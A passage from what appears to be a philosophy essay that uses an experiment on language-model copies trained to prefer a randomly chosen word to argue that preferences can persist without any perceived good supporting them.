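The researchers picked the preferred word at random, so no good supported the preference to begin with. The preference lasts after training because the weights stay as training left them. A preference, in the modest sense, can therefore persist with no good to support it.

The copies picked their word in 88 per cent of trials, but the measure was highest for that word in only 36 per cent. So in at least half of the trials, they picked their word even though the measure was not highest for it. This counts against a possible intellectualist reply, that training made the word look good to the model and that the measure shows this. Training changed what the copies picked much more than it changed the measure, much as repetition made people choose a shape more often without liking it measurably more.

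Nor did the models' own choices sustain the preference. The researchers decided which word to label "chosen", and the training reinforced that word.

Developers could use a model's own picks as its training labels. If the model happened to pick "accordion" slightly more often at first, this training could turn that small lead into a strong preference. But a second copy with the same starting weights, trained in exactly the same way on the first copy's picks, would end up with the same preference without having chosen anything.
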